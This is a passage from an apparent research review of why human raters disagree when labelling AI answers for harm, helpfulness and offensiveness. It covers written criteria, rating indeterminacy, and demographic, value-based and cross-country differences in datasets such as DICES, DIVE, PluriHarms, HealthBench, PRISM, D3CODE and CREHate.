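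Each group discussed the text in two rounds of written chat. Members then chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable", without seeing the others' decisions. Anyone with few disputes to discuss got other texts to label, so people couldn't reduce their workload by agreeing. These precautions matter because, as Schaekermann and colleagues note, earlier research on group decisions found that people may align their opinions to appease each other.

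Workers also chose from six possible sources of disagreement. Several of these correspond fairly well to the explanations of disagreement between raters of AI answers:

| Source of disagreement | What it would suggest about a rating of an AI answer |
|---|---|
| Others could easily miss a relevant detail | Noise |
| Context is missing | Underspecification |
| People may have different definitions in mind | Underspecification or contested content |
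| The text has features that point both ways | A weighting difference |
| The answer depends on personal preferences and taste | Perhaps contested content |
| Someone with more expertise may see more | A difference in skill |

Schaekermann and colleagues found that whether a group resolved its dispute depended partly on the reasons for the disagreement, how large it was at the start, and the amount and quality of the discussion. A dispute may therefore remain unresolved only because the group discussed it badly.

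The option about taste doesn't perfectly fit contested content. A rater who believes that helping someone fast for five days is harmful probably doesn't see this as a matter of taste. She might choose the option about different definitions, or insist that the others have missed something important.

Discussion can be very effective when there is a correct answer. In *Cicero* (2019), live discussion between crowdworkers improved their accuracy at identifying relations in text by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems in which workers saw general justifications. Nobody can calculate a similar improvement in ratings of harmfulness without first deciding which answers are harmful.

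### Written criteria for AI answers

Detailed guidelines would probably help more with harm than with helpfulness. Guidelines for hate speech can list protected groups and give examples of abuse, and guidelines for harm can list dangerous instructions that a model should never give. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, has raters answer a detailed list of questions. Judging helpfulness often means weighing completeness against brevity, and no fixed rule would suit every user. Guidelines could certainly be improved, since the raters for Anthropic's 2022 dataset had instructions about as loose as those Röttger and colleagues gave their personal-view group.

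Questions about harm can also leave open who might be harmed. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated AI-generated images separately for harm to themselves and harm to others, and consistently rated the harm to others as greater. If a questionnaire asked only whether an image was harmful, two people could give different answers because one was thinking of themselves and the other of someone more vulnerable. Asking about each kind of harm separately would remove that source of disagreement without telling raters what to value.

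Part of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical AI, consists of physicians' judgments about whether an AI answer met a specific written criterion, which makes it a good test of what written criteria achieve. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians using 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two raters. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians labelling at random in those proportions would disagree about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.38, within the range of the unfiltered figures for helpfulness in the datasets from Nvidia and others.

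Borgohain and Mariathas used three AI models to classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and about 70% came out as normative. Physicians disagreed somewhat more when a criterion's wording was more normative, but a statistical model that included this wording and the length of the texts explained only about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. This is some evidence that normative wording doesn't explain most of the disagreement, but it is weak because the AI models often classified the same criterion differently and there were few purely factual criteria to compare.

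Missing information mattered more. A separate group process had already sorted some of the users' questions by what made them uncertain.

| Type of question | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Underspecification would explain this pattern. If a patient's question leaves out their age or symptoms, two physicians may imagine different patients. But they can still agree that a good answer should mention when medical knowledge itself is uncertain.

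But this wasn't an experiment, and vague questions may differ from clear ones in other ways. For example, physicians disagreed most about criteria on whether the model asked for the information it needed, which may be hard to judge however clear the instructions are. Missing information also doesn't explain everything, since physicians still disagreed on 13.2% of the cases with no identified uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas calculate that the type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians differed little in overall strictness, so that doesn't explain much of it either. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining disagreement may be noise.

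Researchers have also tested criteria on AI models that act as judges. In *ResearchQA* (2025), human experts' agreement with one another set a ceiling of 84% for how well an AI judge could match their preferences between answers to research questions. The best AI judge fell 12.7 points short of this ceiling without a list of criteria and 9.6 points short with one. This gain of 3.1 points is small, and it reflects how well a model predicts people's choices rather than how much people agree.

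Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that examples and added context tend to bring AI scores closer to human ones, while more complex criteria push them further apart.

An experiment by Han and Kim bears on whether clearer instructions reveal a shared meaning. Five AI judges scored news summaries, and Han and Kim found the parts of the instructions on which the judges differed most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote those parts and, as a control, an equal number of other parts.

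The targeted rewriting raised alpha among the judges from about 0.58 to 0.65, and rewriting the other parts had almost no effect. The judges' interpretations had converged, but their scores were not noticeably closer to those of human experts. Han and Kim repeated the test on HealthBench and on a dataset of chatbot conversations, and found no clear improvement in agreement among the judges or with human scores.

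AI judges may converge for reasons that don't apply to human raters. Still, the result shows that clearer wording can increase agreement without bringing the judges closer to what other people mean by the words. A similar check would be useful when human raters start to agree after a developer revises its guidelines. The developer could ask people who haven't seen the guidelines to judge the same answers, and see whether the raters' labels have moved towards or away from those judgments.

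### Answers with more than one correct label

Raters may also appear to disagree because they have to choose one label when they think two are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, say that more than one label can be reasonable because an item lacks context, which they call ambiguity, or because the property being rated is incompletely defined, which they call vagueness. They recommend letting raters choose every label that could reasonably apply, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it.

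Suppose 100 people label the plan for a five-day fast, and 50 mark it harmful. Perhaps 50 are sure that it is harmful and 50 are sure that it isn't. Or perhaps all 100 agree that the answer is unclear and that either label is reasonable, and half happen to pick each one.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what raters should do when several labels seem right. Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help, and asking the same people again might not either. A rater who always marks unclear answers as harmful would look perfectly consistent, and so would one who always marks them as not harmful. The formula for stable differences would count these two as having a lasting disagreement about harm, although they differ only over what to do when in doubt.

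We don't know how often this happens with human raters. Guerdan and colleagues measured how AI models chose between labels that the models treated as equally reasonable, and found large differences between models and between tasks. They had only forced-choice labels from people, so they simulated a range of answers the raters might have given if allowed to pick several labels.

*Paved with True Intents* hints that uncertainty matters for labels of harm. Its four-point scale included "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", and it reports that raters who disagreed about a user's prompt were usually only one category apart. If one rater chose "uncertain safe" and another chose "uncertain harmful", a dataset that recorded only "safe" or "harmful" would give them opposite labels, even though both were unsure.

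## Safety ratings compared by age, gender, ethnicity and personal values

If raters' values affect what they call harmful, people with different backgrounds should tend to label the same answers differently. Several research teams have therefore compared labels by raters' age, gender and ethnicity, and one team also compared them by personal values.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. This example can't show on its own that the two groups generally differ, because it includes only 23 Black and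 25 White raters and the researchers picked the conversation from several hundred as an illustration.

### The raters in DICES

The conversation comes from DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study how different people judge a chatbot's safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). In each conversation, someone spent at most five turns trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. The dataset has two sets of conversations.

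| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123 (all in the US) |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Expert safety label | No | Yes |

Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups. DICES-350 retained 104 raters, each of whom judged every conversation, so no group can look strict just because it was given worse conversations. Of these raters, 57 were women and 47 were men. Twenty-five were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belonged to Gen Z, the youngest of the three age groups.

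Aroyo and colleagues removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. According to Homan and colleagues, the researchers also looked for people who disagreed with the others unusually often, and checked their answers by hand before removing anyone. In total, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been more careless, but if some of the people removed were sincere dissenters, the remaining ratings show less disagreement than there was among everyone recruited.

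### One "yes" in sixteen answers

The 16 questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. If a rater answers "yes" to any of them, that rater's overall label for the conversation is "unsafe". If there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the overall label is "unsure". Just over 60% of the 36,400 overall labels in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

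The rule can turn small mistakes into large disagreements. Suppose a conversation is perfectly safe, and raters wrongly answer "yes" to 2% of questions, at random. Each rater then has a 28% chance of at least one wrong "yes" among the 16 answers (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Two raters would give different answers to any one question only about 4% of the time, but would give the conversation different overall labels 40% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster in a few raters and a few confusing questions, so the actual effect may be smaller.

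The rule can also hide disagreement. If one rater objects only to misinformation and another only to bias, both count as calling the conversation unsafe, although they disagree about what is wrong with it.

An "unsafe" label in DICES therefore isn't quite a judgment of harm. A rater could think a chatbot's praise for a phone company harmed nobody and still answer "yes" to the question about endorsements. The dataset includes a separate label for harmful content, but the two main analyses of group differences use the overall label.

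### Experts and the crowd

Trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations, also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert gave each label and a pool of five verified it. These gold labels differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and the reverse happened on 4%.

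This lopsided pattern looks like the result of the experts setting a lower bar for "unsafe" than the crowd. If the two groups ranked the conversations identically and differed only in that threshold, all the mismatches would go in the same direction. But a stricter group will also produce lopsided mismatches if its labels are unrelated to the other group's. The sampling plan suggests that the experts called about half the conversations unsafe, which would put the crowd's majority at about 24%. At those rates, unrelated labels would produce mismatches of 38% in one direction and 12% in the other. The actual figures of 30% and 4% are closer to what a shared ranking with different thresholds would produce.

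Taking the majority label also makes the crowd look more lenient than its members. If 45 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe and the rest call it safe, the majority label is "safe". A developer who treated a conversation as unsafe whenever at least a third of raters called it unsafe would get fewer mismatches of the first kind from the same ratings.

The experts may also have noticed dangers that ordinary raters missed, or applied company policies that those raters didn't know. Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, point out that definitions of safety can vary with people's identity, public opinion and how they interpret the law. A gold label from the people who write the guidelines is good evidence of what the guidelines mean, but weaker evidence of what "unsafe" means to everyone else.

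### Combinations of age, gender and ethnicity

Homan and colleagues combined both sets, which gave them 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They used multilevel models, a kind of statistical model that can allow for the fact that ratings by one person, or of one conversation, tend to be similar. In simplified form:

tendency to say "unsafe" = the rater's general strictness + how unsafe the conversation seems to everyone + effects of age, gender, ethnicity and education + random variation

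When each characteristic was analyzed separately, younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe. South Asian and Indigenous raters were stricter than White raters, and East Asian raters were more lenient. A second analysis let the effect of ethnicity depend on gender, age and education. In that analysis, South Asian women were especially likely to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were especially unlikely to.

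Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity matters only in combination with other characteristics. Their simpler model doesn't support this, since it shows clear differences by ethnicity alone. These differences seem to disappear in the model with combinations because its basic figure for each ethnicity describes, roughly, only men with a college degree in the first round of ratings rather than the whole group. The rest of the effect moves into the figures for combinations.

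Ethnicity is also partly a stand-in for country. More than half the raters recruited for DICES-990 were in India, but the models have no term for where a rater lives. The strictness of South Asian raters may therefore be partly due to living in India, or to how Indian contractors trained their staff. Comparing raters of South Asian descent in India and the US would help separate these explanations, but it would require more such raters in the US.

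The characteristics in the models leave most of the variation between raters unexplained. Knowing which rater and which conversation were involved already accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings, and adding demographics raised this only to 60.4%. That small rise isn't good evidence against demographics, because a rater's general strictness already includes whatever their age or ethnicity contributes to it. It is more informative to ask how much raters' strictness still varies once the model knows their demographics. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was about 0.85 without demographics and 0.81 with them and their combinations. (The models with demographics probably leave out the 44 raters who didn't report their ethnicity, so this comparison is not exact.)

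A standard deviation of 0.81 is large. If a typical young Latine woman has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, another with the same education who is one standard deviation stricter would have a 61% chance, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient would have a 9% chance.

Homan and colleagues also used expert ratings of how severe the harm in a conversation was, from "benign" to "extreme". For most ethnic groups, the tendency to say "unsafe" rose with severity about as steeply as it did for White raters, even if the group was stricter overall. We would expect this pattern if the groups had different thresholds for calling a conversation unsafe. The exception was Indigenous raters, whose estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of only 11 percentage points for White raters. But there were just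 ten Indigenous raters, from communities as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

Individuals also differed much more in how strict they were overall than in how strongly they responded to severity. However, severity is a single scale that the experts defined, so two raters could respond to it in the same way and still disagree about whether political jokes are worse than bad medical advice.

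### Agreement within and between groups

A group can be distinctive without being especially strict or lenient. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure whether people agree more with members of their own group than with everyone else. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha within the group, calculate a similar statistic for pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside, and divide the first by the second:

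group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. To test whether a figure could be due to luck, they repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and recalculated it. Here are some results for DICES-350:

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
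| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14* |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26** |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20* |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75* |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54* |

\* Statistically significant. \*\* Still significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own. Gender mattered in combination with ethnicity, since White men agreed more with each other than with raters outside their group, while White women agreed more with outsiders. Only the index for White men remained significant after the correction, and that group had just nine raters.

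Agreement was low even in the group that agreed most, Latine women, whose figure was 0.238. Two Latine women may therefore well disagree about whether a conversation is safe.

A difference in threshold alone may also produce a high index. If two groups rank 100 conversations identically, but everyone in one marks the worst 10 unsafe and everyone in the other marks the worst 30, agreement is perfect within each group and 0.41 between them, so both have an index of about 2.4. A similar difference may explain the result for White men, who chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 among all raters.

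Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared each group's most popular label with the most popular label among everyone else, which averages out much of the variation between individuals. On this measure, agreement was 0.80 between men and women, but only 0.45 between White men and everyone else. The second figure is less reliable because a few changed votes can alter the most popular label in a group of nine.

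### Harm to oneself and harm to others

DIVE, an image dataset, has far more raters. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them, and scored their harmfulness on a five-point scale. Every image got scores from raters in 20 to 30 of the groups.

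Overall agreement was 0.24. The researchers had deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters, trained in safety policy, were split, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher score than a rater from the second, so 0.50 means no difference.

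| Comparison | How harmful do you find this? | How harmful would others find this? |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z and Gen X raters | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All these differences were statistically significant, including the age gap of 0.503. With almost 32,000 responses, even a difference too small to matter can pass a significance test.

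The gaps between groups were smaller when people judged harm to others. This suggests that the groups have fairly similar ideas about which images people will find harmful, and differ more in their own reactions. Some of those different reactions may not be disagreements. If a racist caricature of a Black man upsets a Black rater and doesn't upset a White one, "this is very harmful to me" and "this isn't harmful to me" can both be true. The two raters would disagree about harm only if they gave conflicting answers about harm to the same person.

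The question "How harmful do you find this?" also doesn't specify who might be harmed. Rastogi and colleagues treat it as a question about harm to the rater, but a rater who wasn't upset by an image could reasonably give it a high score because they think it is dangerous. Part of the gap between groups could therefore come from the question being underspecified.

As in DICES, some groups defined by more than one trait agreed more among themselves than broader groups did. The group association index was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Gen Z, and all three results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For most other groups the index was close to 1. These figures use the higher of each rater's two scores, so they don't show whether raters in a group agreed about harm to themselves or about harm to others.

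### How much personal traits explain

Age and ethnicity are at best indirect evidence of values. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, measured values directly. All 100 raters scored the same 150 requests for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about how to traffic children as an example of 100, and told raters to use their own values and judgment in between.

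The raters also filled in questionnaires on their guiding values, moral views, empathy, imagination and knowledge of AI. The researchers reduced the answers to three factors. The first contrasts power and authority with concern for everyone's welfare, the second combines empathy with openness to ideas, and the third contrasts tradition with pleasure and excitement.

| Predictors | Share of variation in scores explained |
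|---|---|
| Features of the request, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% |
| The same kinds of traits, plus combinations of them | 6.9% |

These percentages come from separate models, so they aren't shares of a single total. The model for request features gave each rater their own baseline, so its 27.3% leaves out whatever those baselines explain, such as some raters being stricter than others. The two models for traits gave each request its own baseline, so their percentages leave out how harmful raters in general found each request. The 6.9% and 2.3% also shouldn't be added together, because both models use raters' traits.

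Much of the remaining variation probably comes from the wording of requests, differences between people that the questionnaires missed, individual reactions to particular requests, and noise. Without repeated scores, the models can't separate noise from a steady personal view.

The trait models could explain only a limited share of the variation in scores. Neither allowed a trait to matter more for some requests than for others, so they could predict only whether a rater's scores would be high or low on average. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation is between requests, not raters. Suppose differences between raters' averages make up 20% of all variation. A perfect set of traits would then explain 20%, and the traits in the first model would have explained about an eighth of that.

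But some of that 6.9% could be due to chance. Ten traits unrelated to judgments of harm would be expected to explain about a tenth of the differences between 100 raters' averages, which in this example is 2% of all variation. Twenty-four unrelated predictors, the number in the version with combinations, would be expected to explain nearly 5%. The researchers used a method that discards weak predictors, which should reduce this problem. However, their trait models had no baseline for each rater, so they treated one person's 150 scores as 150 separate pieces of evidence about, say, people with a college degree, which makes weak predictors look stronger than they are. Testing the models on a new group of raters would show how much of the 6.9% is due to chance.

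The traits associated with higher harm scores were mostly experiences and habits, including encountering more toxic behaviour online and using social media more. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower scores. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion to the rater were not retained in the simpler trait model.

Li and colleagues then tested more directly for differences in weighting by modelling interactions between raters' traits and features of the requests. Raters who leaned towards power and authority gave more weight to sexual content and less to fairness and harm to children. The weight raters gave to harm to children also varied with their ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics. These effects were statistically significant but small.

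The disagreement also had roughly the pattern that Williams's account predicts for a thick concept. Raters agreed more about requests written to be harmless than about those in the middle and upper-middle of the range, such as a question about which objects academic papers on self-harm mention most often. But scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary, and scores for "painful" or "tall" would probably follow the same pattern.

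### From groups to individuals

The studies agree less about which characteristics matter than any one of them might suggest.

| | Homan and colleagues, on both DICES sets | Prabhakaran and colleagues, on DICES-350 | Rastogi and colleagues, on DIVE | Li and colleagues, on PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Strictness | Agreement within the group and with others | Harm scores | Harm scores |
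| Age | Younger raters stricter | No significant effect | Almost no effect | Not among the strongest predictors |
| Gender | Women perhaps slightly stricter | No significant effect on its own | Women slightly higher | Women higher |
| Ethnicity | South Asian raters stricter, East Asian raters more lenient | Latine raters more united | Black raters slightly higher than White raters | Not selected as a predictor on its own |

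Some of these results don't conflict, because members of a strict group can still disagree with each other if they are strict about different conversations. The null results are weak evidence that no difference exists, since a study with a couple of dozen people in each ethnic group would detect only large effects. But the larger DIVE study found only small differences, which suggests that the most extreme figures from small groups are partly due to chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues say they limited how many combinations they explored to reduce the risk of finding patterns by chance.

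Even a real difference between groups is a weak guide to how individuals rate. In DIVE, the largest gap was between Black and White raters. If you guessed that a Black rater had scored an image higher than a White rater, you would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess.

Prabhakaran and colleagues cite *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues. Orlikowski's team added a layer for each demographic group to a model that predicts individual raters' labels, and concluded that modelling variation in labels "goes beyond sociodemographics". The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from the average of their group. A developer who recruits one Asian woman to represent Asian women would make this mistake. In DICES-350, Asian women agreed with each other even less than they agreed with raters outside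 their group.

Data on individual raters may be more useful than demographic data. Li and colleagues report that AI safety models predicted people's harm scores significantly better when adapted to individual raters. That would make sense if many raters have fairly steady personal standards that can't be inferred from their demographic group.

Recruiting a varied group of raters can still matter. A small average difference between groups can change the majority label when opinion is evenly divided, and a few conversations, like the one about the lynching tree, may divide groups far more than the average conversation does. But if raters disagree because their values differ, most of those differences seem to be between people in the same demographic group.

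### Values, strictness or knowledge

Consistent differences between groups could come from contested content, different thresholds or different knowledge of the harms. Any of these could explain the ratings of the lynching-tree conversation. The Black raters who called it unsafe may have cared more about a chatbot treating racist murder as a pleasant outing. They may have agreed with White raters that it was mildly bad, but had a lower threshold for "unsafe". Or some White raters may not have known or noticed what a lynching tree was. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans made Black raters more sensitive to the subject, which is compatible with all three explanations.

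The evidence for threshold differences is the most consistent. It includes the lopsided mismatches between experts and the crowd, White men's preference for "safe", and the similar response of most ethnic groups to severity. The four raters for *DisaBench*, who ranked categories of harm almost identically but gave different median scores, also fit this pattern. They gave each prompt three severity ratings, for how urgently someone should respond, how serious the legal consequences were and how much it could harm a person. They agreed less on these narrower questions (alphas of 0.43 to 0.56) than on overall harmfulness (0.63), perhaps because they had no shared idea of where "mild" ends and "moderate" begins.

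A difference in threshold may still reflect values. One rater may have a low threshold for calling an answer unsafe because she thinks a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, while another who dislikes censorship may have a higher one. Or the two may use rating scales differently, as some people rarely give five stars even to a restaurant they love. Asking raters what a developer should do with each answer would help distinguish these cases. If they gave different scores but recommended blocking the same answers, their disagreement would be mostly about the scale.

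*DisaBench* also has some of the best evidence that raters' knowledge affects their ratings. In one of its examples, a model tells a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Someone who has never cooked without sight might overlook this danger without having different values from someone who notices it. The paper reports that each rater gave the highest scores to the categories closest to their own experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical rankings, since raters who rank the categories in the same order should give the same ones their highest scores. With only four raters, neither result is strong evidence.

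Differences in knowledge can't easily explain all the disputes in *DisaBench*, because all four raters had experience of disability. Two of them labelled each of the 525 model responses, and they disagreed on 27%. The rate was 33% for responses that denied people's rights or encouraged them to hide a disability. A fifth person, an expert in testing models for failures, settled the disputes and called 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful. Agreement was lowest about pity. Two disabled people may both know how it feels to be pitied and still disagree about whether a sympathetic reply harms anyone. However, the raters' experience covered several kinds of disability, so a rater with low vision could lack knowledge that a rater with a mental illness had.

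The first question in DICES is whether the rater is familiar with the conversation's topic, so researchers could compare Black and White raters' labels using only the people who said they were. If the gap shrank, ignorance would explain some of it. Raters may not realize what they don't know, though, so a better test would give a random half of them a short note on the history of lynching before they judged the conversation. If the gap remained among those who had read the note, researchers could check whether the two groups ranked a wider set of conversations about race in the same order. This would suggest that the groups had different thresholds if the orders matched, or different views about which kinds of remark are harmful if they didn't.

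## Comparisons of preferences and offence across countries

If different societies have different thick concepts, as Williams thought, raters from one country should agree with each other more closely than raters from several. Researchers have collected ratings from dozens of countries and found differences between them. But these differences are small compared with the disagreement inside each country, and some may come from what people chose to rate, how well they read English or how they use a rating scale.

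### PRISM and the choice of topic

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers the most countries of any project, with ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. All of them spoke English and took part through Prolific, a website for paid online studies.

In an initial survey, participants scored the importance of various qualities in an AI model from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which had averages between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about how important it is for a model to be aligned with people's values (average 54, standard deviation 26). So nearly everyone wants AI to be helpful, but they might still call different answers helpful. The importance people gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how they later rated it in a real conversation.

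Each participant then had about six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two had to be about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The scores rate each answer overall, so they are closer to judgments of "good" than of "helpful" or "harmful".

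People from different places raised somewhat different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised each one. About 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For example, participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

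The ranking of the 21 models also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants were noisy, with only small differences between the top ten models, and the British and American samples included at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most 900 for the rest of the world.

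The bigger problem is that participants chose their own topics. Suppose people in two countries have the same standards. Everyone gives model A 80 for travel advice and 50 for answers about abortion, and gives model B 70 for both. In country 1, 10% of conversations are about abortion and the rest are about travel. In country 2, half are about each.

| | Travel | Abortion | Average in country 1 | Average in country 2 |
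|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 77 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Model A could win in one country and model B in another even if raters in both countries agreed about every answer, because they might discuss different topics. This could easily happen in PRISM, where the topic affected the rankings. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

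Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking the models on a subset of 1,246 people who had each held equal numbers of the three types of conversation. But the types are broad, so if both picked something controversial in their own country, an American could discuss abortion and an Indian could discuss caste.

They also looked for participants who had asked the same question. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. Their preferences still differed, but this only shows differences between individuals, not between countries. Even within the United States, no model pleased most people. When Americans saw the most popular model's answer alongside three others, they chose it only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

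### The same comments in 21 countries

Other researchers have avoided the problem of topic choice by giving everyone the same material.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) describe one of the largest such datasets in *D3CODE*. They had 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale. Each participant rated about 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

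The same team's *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports that average scores differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Raters from Arab countries gave the highest average, 1.19 on a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 4. Raters from Oceania and from the "Sinosphere" (China and several of its neighbours) gave the lowest, 0.80. The gap of 0.39 is modest compared with the variation within each of these regions, where the standard deviation was between 1.19 and 1.48.

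Individuals differed far more than countries.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation in scores |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 39.5% |
| Countries | 2.9% |
| Regions | 0.7% |

The 39.5% probably reflects how high or low each person's scores were in general, so it includes real strictness as well as any habit of choosing high or low numbers.

People from the same region agreed with each other slightly more than with outsiders, as Williams's view would suggest. The group association index was above 1 in seven of the eight regions and highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36. But agreement within every region was low, between 0.09 and 0.14. We would expect more agreement if the people of each region shared a concept of offensiveness that they could apply without much argument. This is only limited evidence against a shared concept, though, since half of the comments were chosen from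 a pool that earlier raters had disagreed about, and a region such as Latin America contains several societies.

Half the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive" language, which mentioned profanity, rudeness and an intention to insult. Regions differed somewhat less in this group. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with the variation expected by chance, was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it. Underspecification may therefore explain part of the gap. But the definition covered only the top of the scale, and raters still had to decide for themselves what counts as rude.

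Davani and colleagues also gave raters a questionnaire about their moral values. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher offensiveness scores, by 0.14 for each point on the questionnaire's five-point scale. The estimated effect of a country's average on the same questions was larger, at 0.27, but with only 21 countries it was much less certain and not statistically significant. These results don't show that a country's values matter less than a person's own.

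Someone who tends to choose high numbers would score high on both the questionnaire and the offensiveness scale, whatever their values. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because that tendency should have affected all six moral concerns, but only care and purity helped explain the differences between regions.

### Country differences and random groups

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares hate speech labels from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Its dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts. After reading a definition and examples, five people from each country labelled each post as hateful or not, and the majority decided the country's label.

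All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts, but most of the disagreement between countries would have appeared even if Lee and colleagues had ignored nationality. One or two votes can easily change a majority of five people, so the researchers also formed random groups of five from all the raters of a post. Two random groups agreed 81% of the time, and two countries agreed 78.8% of the time on average. This comparison somewhat understates any effect of nationality, because mixing people from different countries lowers the random groups' agreement if nationality matters.

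Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7% of posts, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%, well outside the range for random groups. Culture may explain this difference, but the Singaporean raters also came from a different crowdsourcing company, and raters may have lacked local knowledge. Countries agreed on 80.5% of posts from an older, mostly American collection, but on 76.2% of posts that the researchers had collected from particular countries, which included local slang and politics. Raters often disagreed with others in their own country too, with alpha between 0.34 and 0.46 within each country.

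### A reanalysis of eight datasets

Differences between countries could also come from differences in the age, gender or ethnicity of their raters. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked through 1,062 candidate papers and found only eight datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. The eight include PRISM, D3CODE, CREHate and the set of DICES conversations rated in India and the United States.

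They used the World Values Survey to group countries into cultural zones based on two scales. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

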